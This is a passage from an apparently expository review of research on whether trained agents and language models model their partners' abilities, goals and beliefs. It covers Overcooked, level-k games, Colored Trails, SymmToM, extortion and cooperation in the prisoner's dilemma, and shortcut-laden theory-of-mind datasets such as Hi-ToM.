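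The agent without control over its partner's work also met varied partners, but its hidden state contained even less information about their speeds than the single-partner agent's did. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents form models of their partners when they can act on them. This is plausible and fits the argument that training rewards inference only when it improves decisions, but two other explanations are possible. The partner in this comparison worked on one part and changed to the other halfway through, so for half the time the agent had no evidence about one of the speeds. An agent with control also has to decide where to send its partner, and a probe could predict the partner's strengths from traces of that decision. Running both networks on the same recorded episodes would remove the difference in evidence, but not the difference in decisions.

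In a separate experiment, the agents could not see their partners and received only their own location, their orientation and what they were holding. The partner always prepared ingredients, with 0 to 100% of its moves chosen at random, so the agent could adapt only by changing its own work. Agents trained with varied partners made 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

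Mon-Williams and colleagues describe this as partner modelling in blind agents, but they report results only for soup production. An agent could do well with both good and bad partners by going to the pot and, if it found nothing to serve, preparing ingredients itself. It would need to remember its own last attempt but not how competent its partner was. The score for agents without memory is also hard to interpret, because an agent that can neither see the kitchen nor remember it would struggle with any partner. Still, the experiment suggests that an agent can benefit from adapting to its partner without directly controlling it, as long as its own best action depends on what the partner does.

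### Whether the agent uses the model

The researchers changed the agents' training and switched their partners, but they did not edit the hidden states. The agent's behaviour still provides some evidence that it uses what it remembers. The network carries forward only its hidden state, which is 128 numbers, so if the agent's decisions depend on something its partner did earlier that the current state of the kitchen doesn't show, that information must come from the hidden state.

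The agent could still be remembering something simpler than its partner's abilities. It might follow the rule "if the current arrangement is going slowly, swap jobs", which requires only a memory of recent progress. This rule would produce a good division of labour with most partners, and would also explain the recovery after a change of partner. It would be a shortcut, like the copying rule in the matching game.

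Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest starting an agent with the hidden state from an earlier episode and checking whether it adapts faster to the same partner. A stronger test would pair the agent with a different partner. If an agent started with the hidden state from an episode with a fast server and immediately sent a slow server to serve, its memory of the first partner would clearly be guiding its decisions.

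A transplant moves everything in the hidden state, so it can't show which part matters. To find out, researchers would have to change only the pattern the probe reads and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban. Suppose the agent's partner is fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving. Changing the stored serving speed from slow to medium should not affect the agent's choice, because the partner is still better at preparing. Changing it to very fast should make the agent send the partner to serve. An agent that had stored only the decision "send the partner to prepare" would not respond this way.

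Such a test has to let the game continue after the edit. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about games with several players, where one altered action changes the history that all later decisions depend on. A failed edit would also be hard to interpret, because a model can use a piece of information even when changing it in one layer has no effect. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a gridworld and replaced part of its internal activity with activity from a run with the goal or the agent in a different place. Replacing the activity in one layer never changed the model's action in 456 attempts, but replacing it in all layers always did.

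Nobody appears to have replicated the Overcooked study yet, but a related experiment includes an intervention. In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) trained two recurrent agents, an explorer and a chaser. Both earned rewards for visiting new squares, and the chaser also earned rewards for colliding with the explorer. The researchers could decode from an agent's internal activity whether the other was approaching or escaping. They could not do this for agents trained without collision rewards and without being able to see each other.

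The researchers then identified patterns of activity that rose and fell together in the two networks. Agents trained without rewards for collisions had almost no such patterns, even when they could see each other. Removing the ten strongest shared patterns from the chaser's network led to fewer collisions and less time with the explorer in view than removing a similar amount of other activity. This is good evidence that the chaser used information related to its partner, but weaker evidence that it modeled the partner's mind, because a chaser mainly needs to know where the explorer is and was rewarded directly for catching it.

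UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* describes a similar result from Jiang and colleagues, whose agents had to coordinate the timing of their actions. Information about the partner became more important as the agents learned to coordinate, and disrupting the units related to cooperation made the agents cooperate much less.

### Partners with hidden goals

A partner's speed reflects its ability, not its goals. All the partners in the Overcooked study had the same goal, and the agent determined which part of the work they did, so there was no uncertainty about their goals. A test of reasoning about goals would need partners whose goals differ and are hidden from the agent.

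*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) comes closer to this. In one of its gridworlds, an agent earns 1 point for reaching a corner together with its teammate, if that corner is one of the agent's own goals, or 0.2 points for going to the centre alone. Each agent can see a slightly noisy signal of its teammate's goals. When the two had no goals in common, agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, went to the centre less than 30% of the time, although nothing else could earn them a reward. This may be partly because an agent that misjudged such a teammate missed out on only 0.2 points, while cooperating with a suitable one earned 1.

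In the second gridworld, where agents collect different kinds of fruit, the researchers varied how clearly the agent could see its teammate's goals. They compared two versions of their method, one of which had an additional network that learned to predict the teammate's actions. The version with this network earned 5.5% more than the other when the goals were as clear as usual, and 142.6% more when they were hidden. Predicting a teammate's actions therefore seems most useful when its goals are hidden. However, the additional network was also the only part of either version with memory, so the comparison does not show whether memory and task reward would have been enough without the training in prediction.

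Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained a recurrent agent on task reward with a hidden goal, in a much larger world. The agent helps a simulated human build a house in a game based on Minecraft. Only the human knows the design, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. Both players gain a point for each correct change to the blocks and lose a point for each incorrect one.

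The recurrent PPO agent built 0% of the house. A version without memory built 2.2%, and further changes, including an additional training signal for placing the right blocks, raised this to 7.2%. AssistanceZero built 27.0%. Its network learned to predict the design by training on the true design, and it learned its actions from a planner that used those predictions. It did just as well without the planner after training, so the extra computing time for planning does not explain its better result.

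The scoring rule helps explain why PPO failed. If a change is right with probability p, it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half. An agent that can't yet predict the design does better by placing no blocks, but then it gets no reward for learning to predict. Laidlaw and colleagues saw PPO agents settle on building little or nothing. This is a clear example of Ngo's hard paths. Inferring the goal would have earned far more reward, and the agent had memory and a wide variety of designs to learn from, but it did not learn to do so in training.

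The failure may have more to do with the size and noise of this world than with goals themselves. Whatever the cause, some designers prefer not to rely on a recurrent network to form its own model of a partner. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) presents an agent whose recurrent policy could in principle summarise what its partner has done, but the agent is also trained separately to predict the partner's location and future actions.

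A smaller experiment could test goals more directly. The Overcooked partners could want different soups, and the agent would earn a reward only for the soup its partner wants. The test kitchens would need layouts in which partners with different goals sometimes make the same first moves, and partners with the same goal sometimes make different ones. If an agent trained only on that reward still fetched the right ingredients, and fetched different ones when researchers edited its memory of the partner's goal, its success would be much harder to explain as a habit or a memory of the partner's speed.

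## Co-players that adapt and reason in return

The partners in the Overcooked study worked at the same speed whatever the agent did, but many co-players respond to being predicted. Suppose Ann bluffs at cards whenever she has a weak hand, and Bob notices and starts calling her bluffs. His prediction works until Ann notices, which gives her a reason to stop bluffing. An agent facing such a co-player has to predict behaviour that depends partly on what the co-player expects the agent to do. The agent can also choose moves to influence what the co-player learns.

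### Reasoning one step further than the other player

Economists often describe mutual prediction in terms of level-k reasoning. In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) define a level-0 player as one who follows a simple rule without thinking about the other player. A level-k player, for any k from 1 upwards, chooses the best response to a level k − 1 player. These levels nest in the same way as orders of theory of mind.

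In their game, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. A level-0 player asks for the maximum, 20. A level-1 player expects that and asks for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18, and a level-3 player asks for 17. The table gives a player's earnings for each combination of requests.

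| Own request | Other asks 20 | Other asks 19 | Other asks 18 | Other asks 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (level 0) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 19 (level 1) | 39 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 18 (level 2) | 18 | 38 | 18 | 18 |
| 17 (level 3) | 17 | 17 | 37 | 17 |

Each level above 0 wins the bonus only against the level directly below it. A level-3 player who meets a level-1 player earns 17 shekels, less than a player who does no reasoning.

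The best number of reasoning steps therefore depends on how many steps other people take. When 108 economics students played the game, 6% asked for 20, 12% for 19, 30% for 18, 32% for 17 and 6% for 16. Someone who asked for 17 would win the bonus against the 30% who asked for 18, earning 17 + 0.30 × 20 = 23 shekels on average. Asking for 18 would earn 20.4, and asking for 16 would earn 22.4. Against these students, the fourth step of reasoning, from 17 to 16, therefore lowers average earnings. If the other player instead uses the equilibrium mixture of requests, every request from 15 to 20 earns exactly 20 on average, so further reasoning doesn't help.

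A player's choice doesn't prove what reasoning led to it. Most students who asked for 17, 18 or 19 explained their choice in level-k terms, but those who asked for lower numbers often said they were guessing. Only one student explained asking for 16 as a fourth step of reasoning.

Reasoning further is also a poor way for identical agents to divide up work. If two agents both expect the other to take the left-hand job, both go right, and if both anticipate that, both go left. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), language-model agents avoid this by dividing the work using features of the situation that they can all interpret the same way. Hiding the other agents' actions from them did not significantly reduce performance.

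### Negotiating on changing boards

The value of nested reasoning also depends on how predictable the environment is. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) studied this by simulating agents that play Colored Trails, a game in which three players start at the centre of a five-by-five board of coloured tiles. Each player has a goal tile and four coloured chips, and must give up a chip of the same colour to step onto a tile. A player gets 50 points for reaching its goal or loses 10 for each step it falls short, and earns 5 for each unused chip.

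Two players, the allocator and the competitor, each offer a trade to the third, the responder, at the same time. The responder accepts whichever offer is better for it, or neither. Everyone can see the board, the chips and all three goals, so the only thing hidden is how the others reason.

An allocator without theory of mind learns from experience which offers the responder tends to accept. A first-order allocator puts itself in the position of the other two players and works out what they would do given their goals. A second-order allocator allows for a competitor that does the same, and the researchers continued this up to the fourth order. Each group played 1,000 games for practice and one that counted, and the researchers averaged the results over 5,000 groups. Against a competitor without theory of mind, the allocator gained the following number of points from trading:

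| Setting | No theory of mind | First-order |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, chips and goals in every game | 14.8 | 16.8 |
| New board, chips and goals in every game | 0 | 22.0 |

When only the goals changed, allocators without theory of mind still gained a little, and first-order reasoning gave a larger advantage than when nothing changed. Second-order and third-order reasoning brought further gains against competitors that also used theory of mind. Fourth-order reasoning brought no significant gain in any setting.

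The simplest allocator scores 0 partly because it learns about each board separately, and there are 5²⁵ possible boards, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. On a new board it still has its initial belief that the responder will accept anything, so it asks for all of the responder's chips and offers nothing. A neural network that could generalise across boards would probably do better, even without nested reasoning. The 22-point gap is therefore a comparison with a learner that cannot generalise from one board to another.

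When both bargainers reasoned more deeply, neither did better. On the unchanging board, two second-order bargainers each gained 14.4 points, slightly less than two bargainers without theory of mind. The responder's gain rose from 21.4 to 28.1 points, because each bargainer had to offer the responder more to beat the offer it expected from its rival.

De Weerd and colleagues programmed every level of nested reasoning into their agents, which learned only how likely an offer was to succeed and how far to trust each level's predictions. The study is good evidence of when such reasoning is useful, but no evidence that training would produce it.

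### Who has heard what

In *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022) trained agents in SymmToM, a gridworld designed to reward keeping track of what others know. It has three or four agents on a board of 6 × 6 or 12 × 12 squares. Each agent starts with some pieces of information and earns points for hearing new pieces and for passing on pieces that others lack. On each turn it can move one square and say one piece aloud. An agent that has collected every piece can visit its recharge base for a large reward, but it then forgets what the others told it.

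In SymmToM, agents can see the whole board but hear only speakers on neighbouring squares. If the blue and green agents meet on the far side of the board, the red agent has to guess what they told each other before deciding whom to visit. What each agent knew at the start is public, and all the agents have the same goal. SymmToM therefore tests whether agents can track what others know, but does not require them to infer goals.

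The researchers compared agents without memory, agents with a recurrent network, and three designs with a built-in table of who knows what, each making different assumptions about conversations out of earshot. Nobody has calculated the best possible score, so the researchers also compared these agents with a trained agent that received the true table of everyone's knowledge, and with a script in which all the agents meet in the middle, take turns to say what they know, visit their bases and come back. The table shows the average reward per agent in three of the twelve settings.

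| Setting | Script | Given true table | No memory | Recurrent | Best built-in table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 6 × 6, 3 pieces | 39 | 42 | 40 | 39 | 41 |
| 4 agents, 6 × 6, 4 pieces | 60 | 70 | 34 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 agents, 12 × 12, 12 pieces | 99 | 33 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

In the smallest setting, an agent that remembered nothing did about as well as one that knew everything, so tracking knowledge hardly helps there. The second setting is the best evidence that the agents lacked something like theory of mind, because giving them the true table raised their score from 40 to 70. In the largest setting, even agents with the true table earned only a third as much as the script. Their main problem was deciding where to go and what to say, which better theory of mind would not have fixed.

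Sclar and colleagues also tested trained agents in situations meant to require a particular order of reasoning. In the second-order test, red had to anticipate which agent blue would go to meet. All six kinds of agent passed between 69% and 76% of the time, including the agent without memory, which scored 74%. That agent had no record of who had heard what, so a pass is not evidence of second-order reasoning. The agent with the true table never passed a test meant to require only zero-order reasoning. These tests probably measured the agents' habits of movement more than their theory of mind.

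No later work appears to have solved SymmToM. A higher score in the larger settings might tell us little about whether agents reason about each other, since a better method for moving around the board could be enough to raise it.

### Extortion

The prisoner's dilemma has a sharper conflict than SymmToM, where one agent's gain does little harm to the others. In the version used in the research below, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets 2 points and leaves the other with −1. In a single round, defecting always earns a player 1 point more than cooperating. Over many rounds, cooperating can earn more if the other player rewards it. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy that rewards cooperation, cooperates first and then copies the other player's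 last move.

A player can also reward cooperation just enough that the other player keeps cooperating. Suppose Xavier always defects after Yasmin defects, and cooperates 80% of the time after she cooperates. Each time Yasmin cooperates, she loses 1 point and gets back 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points on average in the next round, for a net gain of 0.6. Xavier receives 2 points and loses 0.8 on average, for a net gain of 1.2. Xavier gains about twice as much as Yasmin however often she cooperates. If she adjusts her behaviour to raise her own score, she will end up cooperating all the time.

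This is an example of extortion, which Press and Dyson (2012) describe in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. They prove that a player can enforce such an unequal relation between the two scores, and that an opponent that merely adapts does best by giving in. A player with a theory of mind about the extortioner has another option. Yasmin might realise that Xavier also wants points and would lose them if she refused to cooperate, so she could hold out for a fairer deal. The game then resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses.

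### Agents that allow for their opponent's learning

An ordinary learning agent treats its opponent as part of the environment. Two such agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually learn to defect, because whatever the other is doing at the moment, defecting pays slightly more. A learning-aware agent also considers how its behaviour will change what the opponent learns. An early method called LOLA does this by choosing the agent's own parameters θ₁ to maximise

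J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + α ∂J₂/∂θ₂)

where J₁ and J₂ are the two players' expected scores, θ₂ is the opponent's current parameters and α is the size of its learning step. The agent evaluates its policy against the opponent as it will be after the next update. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts, the researchers were surprised when LOLA agents discovered tit-for-tat. Agents trained with a later method, M-FOS, discovered extortion.

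In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain how extortion can lead to cooperation. Their learning-aware agents learned to extort ordinary learners. When two of these extorting agents then trained against each other, both became cooperative.

The strategy in the example above shows why this can happen. If two players both cooperate in the first round and then follow Xavier's rule, cooperation soon stops, and each earns about 5 points over 100 rounds. If one of them instead returns every act of cooperation, its score rises to about 8, although the other's rises to about 11. Each player can therefore do better by becoming more cooperative, and if both return every act of cooperation, each earns 100.

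Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents learned to cooperate only when they trained against both ordinary learners and other learning-aware agents. A group of only learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection, because no agent could watch another one learn and so discover that rewarding cooperation works. Adding ordinary learners provided that experience. The same reasoning explains when LOLA agents cooperate. Each LOLA agent imagines a copy of its opponent that takes some learning steps. If the copy takes only a few steps, it stays close to the real opponent, and the agents learn to cooperate. After many steps, it becomes an ordinary learner that is worth extorting, so two LOLA agents try to extort each other and both do badly.

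This approach also works outside the prisoner's dilemma. In one small game, two players pick apples, clean a river so that more apples grow, and can temporarily freeze each other. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly and attacked less than agents trained with earlier methods. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language models can also learn to influence a learning opponent, and earn more than that opponent in several repeated games. A summary of past play was not enough without this training.

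### Cooperation from varied opponents

The methods of Meulemans and colleagues need a designer to divide the agents into ordinary and learning-aware ones. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single kind of agent can fill both roles if it meets varied opponents. The agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma per episode, and each has a recurrent network that receives the full history of the episode. An agent plays half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, and it is not told which it is facing. Each fixed strategy consists of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

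The researchers used two training methods. One was a standard method called A2C, which rewards the agent only for its score. The other trains the network to predict everything that comes next in the game, including its own moves and its opponent's. The agent then simulates 15 rounds ahead and chooses moves with probability

π(a | history) ∝ p(a | history) × exp(β Q̂(history, a))

where p is the network's prediction of its own next move and Q̂ is the average score in the simulated rounds. The network then trains on the games played this way, so that good moves gradually become the ones it predicts. Both methods led to cooperation between learning agents. A2C is the better evidence that task reward can be enough, because the other method trains the network directly to predict its opponent.

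Weis and colleagues tested their explanation in stages, first training an agent only against fixed strategies. A simplified case shows why such an agent needs to find out which strategy it is playing against. Suppose a strategy cooperates with probability p after the agent cooperates and q after it defects. By cooperating, the agent loses 1 point now and gains an extra 2(p − q) points on average in the next round, so cooperating is worthwhile only if p − q is more than one half. If p and q are random, that is true for one strategy in eight. Always defecting is therefore the best response to most strategies, but an agent can do better by using a few rounds to find the exceptions. The trained agent did this and settled on a good response to each strategy within the episode. Its weights did not change during the episode, so this was in-context adaptation, a change in behaviour that comes only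 from the history the agent has observed.

Adapting to the opponent left the agent open to extortion. In the next stage, the researchers froze it and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to reward cooperation just enough to make the frozen one cooperate on unfair terms. With A2C, the exploiter scored about 1.25 points per round, leaving its opponent at most 0.75, because the two scores can't add up to more than 2. The exploiter trained with the predictive method scored about 0.9. Weis and colleagues suspect that the A2C exploiter found a more complicated trick that worked on its particular opponent, so its result may not be ordinary extortion.

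They then trained two extortioners against each other. Within an episode, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and training made this cooperation a lasting part of their policies. Agents trained with the predictive method ended up cooperating. Those trained with A2C moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later fell back into mutual defection, so this part of the explanation is less well supported for A2C.

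Training against the full mixture of opponents combines these stages. The fixed strategies keep the agents adaptable, their adaptability makes extortion rewarding, and extortion between learning agents turns into cooperation. Partway through this training, agents began their episodes by trying to extort their opponents, and learning opponents then cooperated more. When the opponent turned out to be a fixed strategy unlike tit-for-tat, the agents mostly defected.

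Two changes to the training made the agents defect instead. In one, they played only against another learning agent. In the other, they still faced both learning agents and fixed strategies, but at the start of each episode they received either the fixed strategy's five probabilities or a signal that the opponent was a learning agent. Weis and colleagues conclude that inferring the opponent's strategy from its behaviour is critical for cooperation.

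The first change fits this conclusion well, but the second is harder to interpret. Telling agents about their opponents makes inference unnecessary, but it also lets them keep separate habits for learning agents and fixed strategies. Without that information, an agent might cooperate with a learning agent because it treats it like a fixed strategy similar to tit-for-tat. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling agents whether the opponent is a learning agent or a fixed strategy, but not the five probabilities. Agents would then still have to infer how each fixed strategy behaves. If they defected against learning agents anyway, cooperation would depend on uncertainty about the kind of opponent rather than on the ability to infer a strategy.

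Cooperation alone would be weak evidence that agents infer anything about their opponents. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes selfish, short-sighted learners that come to cooperate just because some members of the population learn faster than others. The experiments within single episodes are much stronger evidence, because they show agents adapting to their current opponent. Nobody appears to have published a replication yet.

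### Rules of behaviour or aims

A fixed strategy in this study is a list of five probabilities. It has no goal, so an agent that estimates those probabilities understands it completely. The learning agents do have something like a goal, a higher score, but it is the same for all of them, so training never rewards an agent for working out what its opponent wants. The frozen agent's submission to extortion is consistent with this. An agent that understood the extortioner's goal might have refused to cooperate, but training against fixed strategies had given the frozen agent no reason to learn that refusing can change an opponent's behaviour.

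Theoretical work suggests that agents could reason about each other much more deeply. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which inspired the predictive training method, shows that certain idealised agents can form consistent predictions of each other and achieve infinite-order theory of mind. These agents start with an extremely general prior, so the result provides little evidence about what a network with 128 memory units learned from one game.

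To find out whether an agent infers aims, one could change the payoffs so that the same aim leads to a different move. Suppose a co-player repeatedly chooses left or right, and the agent earns an extra point for predicting its choice. Some co-players are selfish and want as many points as possible for themselves. Others are competitive and want to beat the agent by as much as possible. Everyone can see the payoffs, which change halfway through the episode:

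| | Left | Right | Selfish choice | Competitive choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 3 for co-player, 3 for agent | 2 for co-player, 0 for agent | Left | Right |
| Second half | 4 for co-player, 1 for agent | 5 for co-player, 5 for agent | Right | Left |

If the payoffs change so that a selfish co-player would go right instead of left, an agent that has inferred the selfish aim can predict the switch before seeing it. An agent that has only learned "this co-player goes left" will be wrong. The first prediction after the change therefore tests whether the agent inferred the aim, since later ones could come from observing the new behaviour.

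The agents of Weis and colleagues could not take this test, because they trained with a single set of payoffs. Researchers would have to train new agents with many payoff tables and keep other tables for testing. One group of agents could train with co-players that have aims, and another with co-players that follow random rules. If only the first group predicted the switch, that would suggest varied co-players teach an agent to infer aims only if the co-players have them. Researchers would need further tables to rule out other aims, because a co-player that wants the agent to do well would make the same choices here as a selfish one.

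The test should also include co-players that go left whatever the payoffs are. If the first half used several payoff tables, an agent could tell such a co-player from a selfish one and keep predicting "left". An agent that assumed every co-player was pursuing points would mispredict such a co-player.

Another useful control is to replace the co-player when the payoffs change. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* describes such a control in research with 13-month-olds. Like the younger infants in the reaching experiment, they looked longer at a change of object than at a change of place, but only when the same person was reaching. When a different person reached, they looked equally long at both changes, as if they did not expect one person's goal to apply to another. An agent that ties goals to individuals should be uncertain about a new co-player's goal, unless it has learned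 that most co-players want the same thing.

Researchers can also build goal inference into an agent. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) presents an agent that uses Bayesian inference to work out its co-players' goals and carries what it learns about them into later episodes. Such an agent would provide a useful standard for how quickly a trained agent should be able to recognise a co-player's goal.

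## Training language models on stories about beliefs and intentions

Unlike the agents in the prisoner's dilemma, which learned about their opponents only by playing against them, language models start with what they have learned from human text. Several research groups have tried to build on this by training models on short stories about what people believe. Two groups trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and came to opposite conclusions. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, found that the model learned only narrow tricks. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found that it learned a skill that carried over to harder questions and new settings. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the stories the two groups used.

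### False-belief stories

Most of these stories are variations on the Sally-Anne test, in which a character doesn't know that an object has moved and so looks in the wrong place. A model that reports where the object is will get the answer wrong, but other shortcuts can work. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Ullman with GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. In the original story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model correctly answered that the person would expect chocolate. When the bag was transparent, the model's answer didn't account for the person being able to see the popcorn.

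Training takes thousands of stories, so researchers often have a program write them. *HI-TOM* describes a generator that puts five characters in a room with an object. Each character in turn either moves the object to another container or keeps it where it is, then leaves the room. A story has one to three such rounds, and in half of the stories the characters also make false claims about where the object is. The questions range from zeroth to fourth order, and each has 15 possible answers.

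The generator also works out the correct answers, so the stories can be used for training with verifiable rewards. In the version Zhong and colleagues used, the model writes eight responses to the same question, each with reasoning and then an answer. A program gives a response 1 point for the right answer and 1 point for the right layout, but doesn't check whether the reasoning makes sense. The learning algorithm then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all eight have the right layout and two have the right answer, the average is 1.25, so those two are 0.75 above it and the other six are 0.25 below. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

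The main alternative is supervised training, which gives the model the correct answers and directly raises their probability.

### Higher scores on harder questions

Besides Hi-ToM, Sarangi and Salam used two other datasets. FANToM consists of conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM consists of stories produced by a search for plots that are difficult for language models. They trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset and each combination of datasets, with 900 examples from each dataset.

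The copies did much better on the datasets they had trained on. Copies trained on a single dataset improved on it from 44.4% to 82.9% accuracy for Hi-ToM, from 27.0% to 91.5% for FANToM and from 57.5% to 85.1% for ExploreToM. The researchers also tested every copy on OpenToM, a set of more natural stories excluded from training. The untrained model scored 59.2% when it wrote out its reasoning, and the seven trained copies scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. With about 600 test questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

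The copy trained on FANToM did no better than the untrained model on a new kind of question about the same conversations. It had learned to answer questions with two options. When it had to list everyone who knew a certain fact or could answer a certain question, it scored 40.9%, compared with 43.0% for the untrained model.

The results on Hi-ToM were strange in another way. The table gives accuracy for copies trained on different orders of question.

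| Orders in training | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Fourth only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First to third | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The copy trained on the first three orders did best on fourth-order questions, which it had never seen. If it had been working through the nested beliefs one at a time, it should have made more mistakes as the layers increased. Sarangi and Salam concluded that it was exploiting some regularity in the stories, but did not identify which one.

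### The shortcut in Hi-ToM

Zhong and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own training on Hi-ToM and found a likely reason. The answer is almost always the object's location when the outermost character leaves. They report that this rule gives the correct answer to 95% of all questions and 99% of third-order and fourth-order ones.

Here is a story of this kind. Ann, Bob, Carol, Dan and Eve are in the kitchen, and the pear is in the red box. Ann moves the pear to the blue box and leaves. Bob moves it to the green box and leaves. Carol moves it to the yellow box and leaves. Dan moves it to the white box and leaves. Eve leaves without touching the pear. Where does Ann think Bob thinks Carol thinks the pear is?

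Nested reasoning starts from the innermost person and works outwards:

- Carol last saw the pear in the yellow box, so she thinks it is there.
- Bob left before Carol moved the pear. He last saw it in the green box while Carol was watching, so he thinks that Carol thinks it is in the green box.
- Ann left before Bob moved it. She last saw it in the blue box while Bob and Carol were watching, so she thinks that Bob thinks that Carol thinks it is in the blue box.

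The shortcut needs one step. The outermost person is Ann, and the pear was in the blue box when she left.

The rule is less reliable if "outermost" means the first person named in the question. Suppose the question is where Carol thinks Bob thinks Ann thinks the pear is. Carol saw Ann leave while the pear was in the blue box, and knows that Bob saw this too, so the answer is still the blue box. But the pear was in the yellow box when Carol left. In this story, it always works to find which of the named people left first and say where the pear was at that moment.

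The audit by You and colleagues also suggests that the rule isn't quite as simple as it sounds. In stories without false claims, 89.3% of the fourth-order answers matched either the answer to a shorter version of the question or the object's final location. A rule based on the first person named could therefore be right on at most 89.3% of those questions. Zhong and colleagues may have meant the person who leaves first, or tested different questions.

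The order in which people leave may also explain why the trained copies did better on harder questions. Someone who always answers "the blue box" in the pear story is right whenever the question mentions Ann. If the named people are chosen at random, Ann appears in 20% of first-order questions, 40% of second-order, 60% of third-order and 80% of fourth-order. The accuracy of the copy trained only on fourth-order questions rises similarly, from 35.0% to 85.8%.

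The scores of the copy trained on three orders fit a mixed strategy. If it found the right answer two-thirds of the time and otherwise said the object was where it had been when the first person left the room, it would score 73.3%, 80.0%, 86.7% and 93.3%. Its actual scores were 73.3%, 77.5%, 86.7% and 94.2%. The close fit may be partly luck, since real Hi-ToM stories can have several rounds and false claims, and nobody has tested whether the model works this way. But the fit does show that scores can rise without deeper reasoning.

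A rule that infers characters' beliefs from who left first would fail if Ann left but watched through the window while Bob moved the pear. Hi-ToM's stories have no windows, so a model can earn full reward in training without learning that beliefs depend on what a character saw rather than on when they left.

*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already raised doubts about such datasets. Lu, Zhang and colleagues trained models of several sizes on Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. The accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model rose from 23.8% to 85.8% on fourth-order questions that were not in its training. The smaller models also mostly stopped reasoning in writing. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88.4% shorter while its accuracy on Hi-ToM nearly doubled. Supervised training on bare answers worked about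 as well as reinforcement learning, as one would expect if a simple rule is enough to answer the questions.

### Stories without a known shortcut

Zhong and colleagues looked for shortcuts in eight datasets. They gave a language model a sample of questions with the correct answers and asked it to suggest simple rules for answering them. They turned each rule into a short program and tested it on other questions. A dataset failed if some rule beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points, or if superficial features such as answer length predicted the correct answer.

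Hi-ToM, FANToM, ExploreToM and ToMi, an older collection of template stories, all failed. In ExploreToM, one rule answers questions about rooms by naming the only room in the story, or the most prominent one. This rule covers 58% of the dataset and is right 98% of the time. For most of the other questions, naming the last container in the story is enough. Together, the two rules score 87%.

Sarangi and Salam had therefore trained on three datasets with shortcuts and tested on OpenToM, where the audit found none. Zhong and colleagues trained on OpenToM and the three other datasets that passed the audit. ToMATO consists of conversations, while MMToM and MuMA-ToM combine text with videos. They trained separately on each dataset, using a version of the model that can process video for MMToM and MuMA-ToM.

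| Dataset | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning without reasoning | Reinforcement learning with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | 46.4% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 89.1% |
| ToMATO | 67.5% | 87.9% | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| MMToM | 45.0% | 74.3% | Not reported | 83.3% |
| MuMA-ToM | 43.3% | 75.2% | Not reported | 81.1% |

Reinforcement learning with written-out reasoning did best on all four. On OpenToM's questions about location and similar facts, it beat supervised training only on second-order questions, scoring 87.7% against 77.3%. Both methods scored 95.0% on first-order questions.

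The researchers also reversed the correct answers by making small changes to the stories, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 66.0% for the model with supervised training, and from 89.1% to 81.2% for the model trained to reason. Of the questions each model had originally got right, the supervised model must therefore have answered at least 59% correctly after the change, and the model trained to reason at least 79%. This is good evidence that the model trained to reason depended less on wording that happened to go with a particular answer.

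### Whether the written reasoning helps

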